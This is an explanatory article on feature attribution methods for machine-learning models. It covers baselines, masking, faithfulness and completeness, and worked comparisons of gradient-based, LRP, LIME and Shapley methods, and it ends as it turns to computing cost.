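# Feature attribution methods: readability, computing cost, feature interactions and ground truth

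## What does a feature attribution say about a model?

A feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input, called a feature, a score for its share in the output. If a network labels a photograph "fireboat", the attribution gives every pixel a score. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, the attribution gives a score to every column of the application, such as income or years at the current address. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks also use "feature" to mean a pattern in a network's activations. The term "learned feature" distinguishes this second meaning.

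People want such scores because they cannot read most modern models directly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe how developers can use them to debug a network, doctors to find out which part of a scan led to a recommendation, and analysts to extract rules from a network for use in a simpler system.

Attribution is normally post-hoc, meaning that people apply it to a trained model without changing the model. The alternative is to build a model that people can read from the start, such as a short list of rules. Most attributions are also output-driven, meaning that they are based on how the output responds when the input changes, or on gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each input value. They don't describe the computation in between, which makes them widely applicable. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and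 colleagues (2022) say that local methods, which explain one data point at a time, are popular because they work even for complex black-box models.

A purely output-driven method gives the same scores to any two networks that produce the same output for every possible input, even if their internal calculations have nothing in common. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property "implementation invariance" and require it of any good method. They think of attribution as sharing out credit for the output, which doesn't depend on how the network is wired. Someone who wants to know how the network arrived at its answer may see this property as a limitation.

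### The output and the unit of input

To use a feature attribution method, the analyst first has to treat the model as a function f that takes a list of features and returns one number. For a model of house prices, the number is the predicted price. A classifier returns a number for each class, so the analyst has to pick a class and then a scale. Two common scales are the logit, which is the raw score for the class and can take any value, and the probability, which lies between 0 and 1.

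Attribution scores depend on whether the model's output is measured as a logit or a probability. In a two-class model, raising the logit from 0 to 2 lifts the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, while raising it from 4 to 6 lifts the probability only from 0.982 to 0.998. A word that adds 2 to the logit may therefore look decisive or negligible on the probability scale, depending on the other words in the sentence.

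An analyst can also explain the loss, which measures how wrong the prediction was. This requires the true label, and the attribution then shows which features made the prediction more accurate rather than which pushed it up. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies published methods of both kinds and notes that the same approach works on any function that can handle missing inputs, including a single node inside a network.

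The analyst also chooses the unit of input. The features of an image can be pixels or patches of pixels, and those of a text can be words, sentences or tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features if each pixel counts as one, and 100 if the analyst cuts it into squares of 10 by 10. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) warns that scores for different units are not directly comparable unless the researcher states how the small units map onto the large ones.

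### Masking, baselines and the value function

A natural way to find a feature's share in the output is to compare the model's output with and without that feature. Most models cannot run on an input with missing values. A network for pictures of 10,000 pixels, for example, needs 10,000 values, so the analyst has to replace any that are removed. This replacement is called masking. Each run of the model on an input, usually a masked one, is called a model query.

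The replacement values come from a baseline, a reference input (or a set of them) against which the analyst measures each feature's contribution. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by pointing to how people assign blame, which involves comparing what happened with a situation in which the supposed cause was absent. They propose a black image as the baseline for object recognition and a vector of zeros for text. They also recommend checking that the model's output on the baseline is close to zero, so that the scores divide up the output itself and a reader can ignore the baseline.

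Covert and colleagues list many other ways to mask features, including using grey pixels, blurring, filling the gap with a generative model's output, averaging over values drawn from a dataset, and training a separate model for each set of features. Each baseline implies an assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing, as *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) stresses for image networks. With a black baseline, a black pixel scores zero because replacing black with black changes nothing, which is a problem if the picture shows a black cat. Blurring avoids this problem, but large smooth shapes such as mountains remain visible, so blurring does not really remove them. Values drawn from other data points look natural individually but can form combinations that never occur in reality.

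The choice of output and masking method determines the value function v. For every set S of features, v(S) is the model's output when the features in S keep their actual values and all the others are masked. It equals the ordinary prediction when S contains every feature and the baseline output when S is empty. A model with 20 features has 2^20 such sets, a little over a million, which is too many values for anyone to take in, so an attribution condenses them to 20 numbers. Covert and colleagues showed that 26 existing explanation methods follow this pattern and differ only in how they remove features, which output they track and how they summarise the result.

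### A worked example

For example, a model with two features, f = 3a + 2b, predicts 17 for the input a = 5, b = 1. The table gives the value function and the resulting scores for three ways of masking.

| Features kept | Masked values from (0, 0) | Masked values from (4, 3) | Masked value inferred from the kept feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Only a | 15 | 21 | 17 |
| Only b | 2 | 14 | 17 |
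| Both | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Scores for (a, b) | (15, 2) | (3, −4) | (−0.5, −0.5) |

Each score is the feature's coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its baseline value. With the baseline (0, 0), that difference is the value itself, so feature a gets 3 × 5 = 15 and feature b gets 2 × 1 = 2. Practitioners have long inspected these products of coefficient and value to debug linear models. With the baseline (4, 3), feature a is 1 above its baseline value and gets 3 × 1 = 3, while feature b is 2 below and gets 2 × (−2) = −4.

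The model, the input and the prediction are the same in both columns, but the score of b changes from positive to negative. Both pairs of scores are correct. The scores (15, 2) explain why the output is 17 instead of 0, and the scores (3, −4) explain why it is 17 instead of 18. If (4, 3) describes the average customer, a customer would probably want the second pair, because it shows what sets this case apart from the usual one.

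In the last column, the average of the data is still (4, 3), but b always equals 11 − 2a, so each feature determines the other. If a is 5, b must be 1, and vice versa. An analyst who masks one feature by filling in its expected value given the other gets an output of 17, whichever feature is masked. Knowing either feature is therefore enough to move the output from 18 to 17, so a rule that treats the two alike gives each a score of −0.5. The score for a is now negative too, even though the function rises with a.

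Researchers disagree about which kind of masking is right when features are correlated. The middle column relies on the inputs (5, 3) and (4, 1), which never occur in this dataset, and a model's output on impossible inputs may be a poor guide to its ordinary behaviour. The last column avoids these inputs, but it mixes what the model computes with correlations in the data. Sarpong and Commey describe both positions and note that the two kinds of masking agree only if the features are independent. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they ask researchers to publish the output, the unit of input, the baseline and the masking along with the scores. Without these details, b's score of −4 in the example tells a reader very little.

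All three pairs of scores do sum to the output minus the baseline output: 15 + 2 = 17 − 0, 3 − 4 = 17 − 18, and −0.5 − 0.5 = 17 − 18. This property is called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues describe it as a check that the scores leave nothing out, and they think it matters most where people use the output as a number, as with an insurance premium. Some methods lack it. Completeness fixes only the total, so scores of (10, 7) would satisfy it in the first column just as well as (15, 2).

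### Heatmaps and bar charts

For an image, software turns each pixel's score into a colour and lays the colours over the picture to make a heatmap, also called a saliency map. For a text, it shades each word by its score. For a table, it usually draws a bar chart with one bar per column, where positive bars point one way and negative bars the other.

This format caught on partly because it is easy to read. Each feature gets one number, shown on the input itself, so readers need no new vocabulary or knowledge of the network. A person couldn't make use of a list of 10,000 pixel scores, but can read a bright patch over a dog's head in a second. The format also looks much the same across models and attribution methods.

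A chart can hide information about the scores, though. Sarpong and Commey want researchers to state whether they took absolute values, normalised, clipped, smoothed or thresholded the scores before showing them. Taking absolute values turns (3, −4) into (3, 4). Feature b then looks the most important, and the chart doesn't show that it lowered the output. Many software tools also average the absolute scores over all the training data to rank the features for the whole model. Okeson and colleagues call such rankings makeshift, because the local methods behind them were never meant to give an overall view.

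### Faithfulness and plausibility

A heatmap can be easy to read but wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece on language-processing models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two qualities that many papers had confused. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. An explanation can have one without the other, and they consider it dangerous to confuse the two. In their example, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with one that looks odd.

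They also invent a case to show that an explanation's usefulness does not prove its faithfulness. In it, a system highlights random content words whenever the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words played no special part in any of the answers.

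Human approval therefore cannot test whether a heatmap is faithful to the model. A person who could tell whether the heatmap was right would already understand the model and wouldn't need the heatmap. An odd-looking heatmap can also be faithful. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied their method to a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, some of the score fell on the leaf. The network may well have used the leaf as a clue, though a viewer might think the method was faulty.

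Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since anything simpler than the model must lose some information. They would rather researchers measure degrees of faithfulness than grade explanations as pass or fail. Measuring faithfulness remains difficult. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they still have to use indirect tests, whose results can vary across tasks and models.

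The format of an attribution can make it unfaithful. People who treat heatmaps as faithful assume that the parts of the input contribute independently of each other, according to Jacovi and Goldberg, who do not necessarily endorse that assumption. It holds for 3a + 2b with a fixed baseline, because a adds the same amount whether or not b is masked. It fails wherever there is an interaction, which is the difference between the combined effect of several features and the sum of their separate effects.

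Anyone choosing between attribution methods can compare how easily a person can read the result, how many model queries the method needs, how much it preserves of the interactions between features, and, where ground truth exists, how well its scores agree with it. Ground truth here means an independently known answer to which features matter.

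## How do the main methods compute their scores?

Attribution methods fall into two broad families. Gradient methods send a signal backwards through the network, from the output to the input, so they need the network's weights. Masking methods replace some features with baseline values, run the model again and compare the outputs. They need only the model's outputs, so they work on models available only through a web interface and on models without gradients, such as collections of decision trees.

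The function f = min(a + b, 1) shows how the methods differ. Its output equals a + b until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. A classifier of film reviews might behave like this if either "superb" or "delightful" alone were enough to make it certain that a review is positive. For the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the value function is 0 when both features are masked and 1 when at least one is kept. A complete method must therefore give a and b scores that sum to 1.

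### Plain gradients and SmoothGrad

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know which pixels of a photograph supported a given class. In a linear model, the coefficients answer this. A deep network is not linear, but very close to any one image its class score behaves almost like a linear function, and the coefficients of that function are the partial derivatives of the score, which together make up the gradient. The attribution is the size of the derivative:

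score(i) = |∂f/∂x(i)|

One backward pass through the network computes the derivatives for every pixel. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one each for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest.

They used these maps to locate objects in a 2013 competition, with a network that had learned only from whole-image labels. Their error rate was 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner, which had more detailed training labels. A map may pick out only the most distinctive part of an object, so they used the bright pixels as a starting point for a program that spread outwards to pixels of similar colour.

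The gradient of min(a + b, 1) at (1, 1) is (0, 0), because the sum is 2 and a small change in either feature leaves it above 1, so the output stays the same. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a one-feature version of this case, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. As x goes from 0 to 2, the output goes from 0 to 1, yet the gradient at x = 2 is zero. They require a method to give a feature a non-zero score whenever the input and baseline differ only in that feature and their outputs differ too. Plain gradients fail this test. The zeros correctly describe the effect of tiny changes, but they don't divide the output between the features, so plain gradients are not complete.

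Gradient maps give every pixel a value, so they are very detailed, but they are also speckled with bright dots that look random to a person. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) consider two explanations. The network may rely on scattered pixels, or the derivatives may change so much with tiny changes to the image that their value for any one image means little. To examine the second explanation, they added a fixed pattern of noise to an image in increasing amounts, all too faint for a person to see. The network classified every version correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed sharply as the noise increased.

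Their remedy, SmoothGrad, is to add random noise to the image, compute the gradient map, repeat this n times and average the maps:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σ gradient map of (x + noise)

The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps when σ was 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 samples. In 200 random images, they found SmoothGrad maps more coherent than plain gradient maps. However, they judged the maps by eye, without ground truth, so their result is about plausibility. Their explanation that the derivatives jump is also a conjecture, and they allow that the noise might sharpen the maps for some other reason.

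SmoothGrad leaves some of the speckle. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of it to samples that fall outside the valid range. For example, a white pixel already has the highest possible value, so adding noise pushes it past the maximum in about half of the samples. *AdaptGrad* estimates that up to 12.62 per cent of the noise comes from this source.

SmoothGrad does not help with min(a + b, 1) either. With σ = 0.2, only about one sample in 5,000 has a + b below 1, so nearly all the gradients in the average are zero. Averaging over a small neighbourhood smooths out derivatives that fluctuate rapidly, but here the flat region is much wider than the neighbourhood.

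Display choices also affect how these maps look. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer maps for ordinary photographs, since the derivatives for a ball are negative when it is dark on a bright background and positive when it is white on a dark one. They also cap the highest one per cent of values, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

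### Gradient times input

A simple variation is to multiply each derivative by the value of the feature:

score(i) = x(i) × ∂f/∂x(i)

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes gradient times input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if a feature were zero. The estimate is exact for a linear model such as 3a + 2b, where the scores at the input (5, 1) are (15, 2), as in the first column of the earlier table. For other models, the estimate assumes that the current slope continues to zero. That assumption fails for min(a + b, 1), where the slope at the input is 0 and both features therefore score 0 × 1 = 0. Gradient times input is therefore not complete in general.

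The maps look cleaner than plain gradient maps. Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of this sharpness may come from the photograph rather than the attribution, because an edge between black and white in the picture will appear in the product even if the gradient map has no edge there. The multiplication also gives every zero-valued pixel a score of zero, so if zero stands for black, the maps never highlight black objects, just as with a black baseline.

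### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to get past flat regions while still using only gradients, which preserves implementation invariance. The method collects gradients all the way from the baseline to the input. With a black baseline, the analyst starts from a black image, brightens it in small steps until it becomes the actual photograph, computes the gradient at each step, takes the average and multiplies it by the difference between the input and the baseline. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the score of feature i is

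score(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x(i) dt, with t running from 0 to 1,

where x is the input and x′ is the baseline.

For min(a + b, 1), both features equal t along this path, so their sum is 2t. Both derivatives are 1 in the first half of the path, where the sum is below 1, and 0 in the second half, where the function is flat. Each feature's score is its average derivative, 1/2, times its distance from the baseline, 1, so the scores are (1/2, 1/2).

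These sum to 1, as completeness requires. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, which says that adding up the slope at every point of a path gives the total rise from one end to the other. In practice the analyst takes a finite number of steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the scores add up to roughly the right total and taking more steps if they don't.

The function has a corner halfway along the path, where the sum is exactly 1. It has no derivative there, but a single point does not affect the integral. Real networks have many such corners. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that the scores for networks built from ReLU and max functions match those for smooth approximations of the same networks.

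The scores depend on the path. If a rises from 0 to 1 before b starts to move, the output reaches 1 while b is still 0, and the scores are (1, 0). If b rises first, they are (0, 1). All of these paths satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line on the grounds that it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two features that are interchangeable in the function and have equal values in both the input and the baseline.

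They also made broader claims that Integrated Gradients is the only method with certain desirable properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that later work found counterexamples, and they offer four new sets of conditions, each of which singles out Integrated Gradients within a defined class of methods. One set requires completeness, a score of zero for any feature the function ignores, and a condition called symmetric monotonicity. It also requires that the scores for a weighted sum of two models equal the same weighted sum of their separate scores. Whether Integrated Gradients is the right method then depends on whether the analyst wants those properties.

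Integrated Gradients maps are as fine-grained as plain gradient maps and tend to show the distinctive parts of an object better than gradient times input maps do. They can still be noisy, and Smilkov and colleagues found them less coherent than SmoothGrad maps. On a retinal scan, Sundararajan and colleagues found that the scores were concentrated on a few pixels that seemed to be lesions, with negative scores inside each lesion and positive scores around its edge. Completeness lets an analyst add up the scores for groups of features. For a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a biological target, Sundararajan and colleagues calculated that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46 per cent of one prediction and all other pairs −3 per cent.

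### Grad-CAM

Convolutional networks, a common design for image recognition, contain layers that produce grids of numbers called activation maps. Each map records how strongly one learned feature, such as a patch of fur, is present at each place in the image. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses these maps to score regions of the image instead of following the gradient all the way to the pixels.

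Grad-CAM was meant to fix two problems with earlier methods. The pixel-level methods compared in the paper often produced almost the same map for every class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for "cat" and "dog" each highlighted both animals. An earlier technique, class activation mapping, did separate the classes, but it worked only for networks with a particular final stage, so people had to alter and retrain most networks before using it.

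Grad-CAM first finds a weight for each activation map A(k). The weight is the derivative of the class score y with respect to the map, averaged over all Z positions in the grid. The method then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

weight(k) = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂A(k), summed over all positions

heatmap = ReLU(Σ weight(k) × A(k)), summed over all maps

Suppose that, for the class "cat", a map for fur has a weight of 0.5 and a map for water has a weight of −1. A place with a fur value of 4 and a water value of 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 1. A place with a fur value of 0 and a water value of 3 gets −3, which the ReLU turns into 0. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative totals because the places with those totals probably belong to other classes.

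The result is a smooth but coarse map. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last convolutional layer has a 14 by 14 grid, which software stretches to the size of the photograph. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell is 16 pixels wide. The map shows where the cat is, but not which details led the network to classify it as a "tiger cat". To recover the details, they multiply the heatmap by a map from guided backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient that drops negative values on the way back through the network. The combined map, called Guided Grad-CAM, highlights the cat's stripes.

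Boxes drawn from Grad-CAM maps located objects with an error rate of 56.51 per cent for the top prediction, compared with 61.12 per cent for boxes drawn from plain gradients on the same network. This is consistent with how Grad-CAM maps tend to cover whole regions.

Grad-CAM is not complete. In CAM, the older technique, the map's values before any cut-off average to the class score, apart from a constant. Grad-CAM applies the same idea to networks whose later layers are not linear, so its weights are only an approximation, and the ReLU then removes the negative values. It also cannot be applied to min(a + b, 1), which has no activation maps.

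### Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, wanted to split a prediction into evidence for and against a class. Their method, usually shortened to LRP, treats the output as a quantity of "relevance" and hands it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron j divides its relevance R(j) among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

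relevance passed from j to i = R(j) × z(i, j) / z(j)

Here z(i, j) is the activation of neuron i times the weight of its connection to j, and z(j) is the total input to j, including the constant bias term. A neuron with a relevance of 6 and incoming contributions of 4 and 2 passes back 4 and 2. If the same neuron's contributions are 4 and −2, which sum to 2, it passes back 12 and −6.

As the second case suggests, the numbers can become very large when positive and negative contributions almost cancel. Bach and colleagues offer two remedies. The epsilon rule adds a small number to the denominator to keep it away from zero. The alpha-beta rule distributes relevance separately among positive and negative contributions, and the analyst sets how much weight each group gets.

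LRP's guiding principle is conservation, meaning that the total relevance should stay the same from layer to layer, which would make the scores complete. In practice, the biases and the small number in the epsilon rule absorb some of the relevance, so the pixel scores add up to the output only approximately. Conservation also doesn't determine the scores uniquely. Bach and colleagues construct a rule that conserves relevance perfectly but gives every pixel the same sign as the output, so no pixel can count as evidence against the prediction. LRP is therefore a family of methods, and a report that mentions only "LRP" doesn't specify which rule was used.

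Shrikumar and colleagues proved that in networks made of piecewise linear parts, such as ReLU, the basic rule gives the same scores as gradient times input. For min(a + b, 1), it therefore gives (0, 0) and assigns the whole output of 1 to the biases.

Other rules can give different scores, which may depend on how the network is wired. Two small networks compute min(a + b, 1) for every input, one as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) and the other as (a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 1). Take the input (1, 1) and a version of the alpha-beta rule that follows only positive contributions. In the first network the ReLU outputs zero and the entire output comes from the constant, so the scores are (0, 0). In the second network the output is 2 − 1. The rule ignores the −1 and traces the output of 1 back through the 2 to a and b equally, so the scores are (1/2, 1/2). Sundararajan and colleagues criticise LRP for this kind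 of dependence, which violates implementation invariance.

Shrikumar and colleagues proposed a related method, DeepLIFT, to deal with flat regions. It compares each neuron's activation with its activation on the baseline, and passes back the differences. In the first of the two networks, the input to the ReLU falls by 2, from 1 at the baseline to −1, while its output falls by 1, from 1 to 0. Each unit of change in the input therefore counts for half a unit in the output. Features a and b each supply half of the change, so the scores are (1/2, 1/2), and the second network gives the same result. DeepLIFT is complete, but Sundararajan and colleagues found other pairs of equivalent networks for which it gives different scores.

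Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognise DNA sequences that contained both of the short patterns GATA and CAGATG. DeepLIFT gave high scores to both patterns in the sequences they examined, while gradient times input missed GATA.

LRP maps have the same resolution as the input, and the sign of each score shows whether a pixel counts for or against a class. When Bach and colleagues used LRP to find the evidence that a handwritten 2 was a 6, the lower part of the digit scored positive and the upper arc, which a 6 does not have, scored negative. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies LRP to tissue images and colours positive pixels red and negative ones blue. It uses the epsilon rule for the final layer and the alpha-beta rule for the convolutional layers below, which is a common combination.

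### Occlusion and random masks

The simplest masking method is to cover one part of the input and see how far the output falls:

score(i) = f(x) − f(x with feature i masked)

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. They wanted to know if the network was recognising the object or relying on its surroundings. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian" and changed the predicted class to "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, covering a wheel lowered the probability of the correct class the most.

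An occlusion map is about as coarse as the square the analyst uses to cover parts of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues observed that Grad-CAM maps look very similar to occlusion maps but take a fraction of the computation.

Like the gradient, occlusion gives (0, 0) for min(a + b, 1), but for a different reason. The gradient is zero because it covers only tiny changes. Occlusion makes a large change, taking a from 1 to 0, but b holds the output at 1. Likewise, a holds it at 1 when the analyst masks b. The scores sum to 0 instead of 1, so occlusion is not complete. For the film review, it would suggest that neither "superb" nor "delightful" affected the prediction.

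RISE, another method for images, runs the model on many copies of the picture, each with many parts masked at random. It scores each pixel by the model's average output over the copies in which that pixel was visible. Sarpong and Commey group RISE with occlusion and LIME, where the analyst's main choice is how to generate the altered inputs.

If each feature of min(a + b, 1) has an even chance of staying visible, the output is 1 in every copy that shows a, so a scores 1. So does b, and the total is 2, so RISE is not complete. An extra feature that the function ignored would score 3/4, the average output over all the copies, so only the differences between scores are informative. RISE's maps tend to be soft because each one is an average of many overlapping masks, and they are somewhat grainy if the number of copies is small.

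### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. It also uses random masks, but it fits a surrogate to the results, a simpler function that people read in place of the model. The surrogate is normally linear:

g(z) = φ(0) + φ(1)z(1) + … + φ(d)z(d)

Each z(i) is 1 if feature i is kept and 0 if it is masked, and the coefficients φ(1) to φ(d) are the scores. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes the procedure. The analyst masks the input in many ways and records the model's outputs. A regression then finds the coefficients that minimise the surrogate's squared errors, with more weight on masked inputs that resemble the original and a penalty for complicated surrogates. For text, masking a word means setting its count to zero. For images, LIME divides the picture into "superpixels", small regions of neighbouring pixels, and replaces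 a masked region with an average of the pixels around it.

Masking the two features of min(a + b, 1) in all four possible ways gives outputs of 0, 1, 1 and 1. If all four count equally and there is no penalty, the best linear fit is 1/4 + a/2 + b/2, so the scores are (1/2, 1/2). Each coefficient is the average output with the feature kept minus the average output with it masked, which for a is 1 − 1/2. Because the function rises and then goes flat, a linear fit cannot match it exactly. This one is off by 1/4 at all four points, and at the actual input it predicts 1.25 instead of 1.

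The scores sum to 1 here, but LIME does not guarantee this. If the weight halves with each masked feature, the same masked inputs give lower scores of (1/3, 1/3), because the fit depends more on inputs near (1, 1), where the function is flatter. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's usual weights, penalty and loss function are heuristic choices that can break completeness.

A LIME explanation of an image shows solid patches, one for each superpixel. They are easy to make out and have none of the speckle of a gradient map. However, the segmentation program determines their boundaries, and LIME can't separately score anything smaller than a superpixel.

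### Shapley values

Occlusion removes each feature only from the full input. Shapley values, which come from the theory of how players in a cooperative game should share their winnings, also measure what a feature adds when some or all of the others are missing. For a model with d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i added) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S.

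The second bracket is the change in the output when i joins the set, and the first bracket is a weight. If all the features start out masked and the analyst reveals them one at a time in a random order, the weight is the probability that the features revealed before i are exactly those in S. With three features, it is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each of the two sets with one feature, and 1/3 for the set with two. The Shapley value is thus the average change in the output when the analyst reveals feature i.

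For min(a + b, 1), the features can be added in two orders. Adding a first raises the output from 0 to 1, while adding it second changes nothing because b has already raised the output to 1. The average change is 1/2, and the same holds for b, so the scores are (1/2, 1/2). Shapley values are always complete, because in every order the changes add up to the full difference between the baseline output and the prediction.

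Shapley values had already been used to explain models when Lundberg and Lee gave a general argument for them. They considered all methods whose explanations take the additive form used by LIME, which they say include LRP and DeepLIFT. They proved that among these methods, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The scores are complete, a feature that is absent from the input scores zero, and the scores are consistent. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, the feature's score does not fall. They named these scores SHAP values.

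The proof takes the value function as given. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected output given the kept features, as in the last column of the worked example with 3a + 2b. This expectation is hard to compute, so they usually assume that the features are independent, which means replacing the removed features with values from other data points. Under that assumption, the Shapley values for the example are (3, −4), as shown in the middle column.

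Shapley values and Integrated Gradients agree on min(a + b, 1) at (1, 1), but they can differ on other functions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(a, b) with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). Along the straight path from the baseline to the input, a is always the smaller value and determines the output, so Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0). Revealing the features one at a time changes the output only when the second one appears, whichever that is, so the Shapley values are (1/2, 1/2). Integrated Gradients credits the feature that limits the output, while Shapley values reflect the need for both features. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it somewhat subjective which result is better.

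### KernelSHAP

The Shapley formula uses the model's output for every possible set of features, which is impractical for all but small models. Lundberg and Lee showed that the same scores come out of a linear regression like the one in LIME, provided that there is no penalty for complexity and each masked input has the weight

π(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|)],

where C(d, |S|) is the number of different sets with |S| features. They called this version KernelSHAP. Its practical advantage is that the analyst can run the regression on a sample of the sets and estimate all the scores together.

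With four features, a set with one or three features has a weight of 1/4 and a set with two has a weight of 1/8. Sets that are nearly empty or nearly full therefore count most. LIME's weights instead fall steadily as more of the input is removed. For the empty set and the full set, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite, so the surrogate must match the model exactly at those two points. This exact match guarantees completeness, which software enforces as a constraint.

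For min(a + b, 1), the constraint fixes φ(0) at 0 and the sum of the two scores at 1. The remaining two masked inputs each have an output of 1 and a weight of 1/2. Scores of 1 for both features would fit these outputs exactly, but the scores must sum to 1, so the regression's error is smallest at (1/2, 1/2).

Shapley values appear most often as bar charts for tabular data. For images, analysts usually score patches or superpixels because there are too many pixels to mask one by one, and the maps look much like LIME's. KernelSHAP scores vary from one run to the next when the sample of sets is small. Lundberg and Lee proposed Deep SHAP, a faster version for neural networks that uses DeepLIFT's backward pass to combine Shapley values for small parts of a network. Deep SHAP needs access to the network's weights.

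| Method | Access needed | Complete? | Scores for min(a + b, 1) | Appearance on images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Weights | No | (0, 0) | Fine-grained, noisy |
| SmoothGrad | Weights | No | Almost (0, 0) | Fine-grained, less noisy |
| Gradient times input | Weights | No | (0, 0) | Sharp, but shows edges of the photograph |
| Integrated Gradients | Weights | Yes | (1/2, 1/2) | Fine-grained, some noise |
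| Grad-CAM | Weights, activation maps | No | Does not apply | Smooth, coarse |
| LRP | Weights, activations | Approximately | Depends on the rule and the wiring | Fine-grained, with signs |
| DeepLIFT | Weights, activations | Yes | (1/2, 1/2) | Fine-grained, with signs |
| Occlusion | Outputs | No | (0, 0) | As coarse as the square |
| RISE | Outputs | No | (1, 1) | Soft, some grain |
| LIME | Outputs | No | (1/2, 1/2) with equal weights | Solid patches |
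| Shapley values, KernelSHAP | Outputs | Yes | (1/2, 1/2) | Solid patches |

### Language models and other transformers

Most of these methods date from between 2013 and 2017, when research focused mainly on image networks. They are still standard. Sarpong and Commey, for example, organise their 2026 survey around Shapley, path-based, gradient, perturbation and Grad-CAM-style methods. Current language models are transformers, and some of the older methods need changes to work on this type of network.

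Masking methods work on text without changes, since an analyst can delete words or replace them with a blank and run the model again. Gradient methods need an extra step because one can't take a derivative with respect to a word. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, so the analyst computes a score for each number and adds these up to get the token's score. Sundararajan and colleagues used Integrated Gradients on text in this way. In a system that translated "good morning ladies and gentlemen" into German, most of the score for "Morgen" went to "morning".

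LRP had to be adapted for transformers. According to Bach and colleagues, their rules apply directly where a neuron adds up one term per input and then applies a function to the sum. Transformers also contain attention layers, which determine how much each token draws on the others. These layers multiply pairs of values that both depend on the input, so it isn't obvious how to divide the product's relevance between them. Early versions for transformers, from 2022, used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that they left out the blocks that transform the data between attention layers. The paper describes a simple rule that passes relevance unchanged through the activation functions in those blocks.

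In 2024, Achtibat and colleagues presented AttnLRP, a version of LRP with rules for attention layers. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies an efficient form of it to forecasting models. This form computes gradient times input, but modifies the gradient wherever the signal passes through a nonlinear function, an attention layer or a normalisation layer (which rescales the activations). It needs only one backward pass. To rank the inputs for the whole model, the paper then averages the absolute scores over the data.

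Writing rules for each new architecture is laborious. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes DynamicLRP, which uses the record of elementary operations that standard software keeps while a model runs. The program works backwards through this record from the output. It normally processes an operation only after that operation has received relevance from all the later operations that used its result, then distributes the total to the operation's inputs. Because the rules are defined for basic operations such as addition and multiplication, the same program can handle models with very different designs.

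## How much computing does each method need?

The amount of computing an attribution needs depends mainly on how many times the model is run. One run from input to output is called a forward pass or a model query. A backward pass that computes gradients only for the input takes roughly as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so a plain gradient, which needs one of each, takes about as much computing as two model queries.

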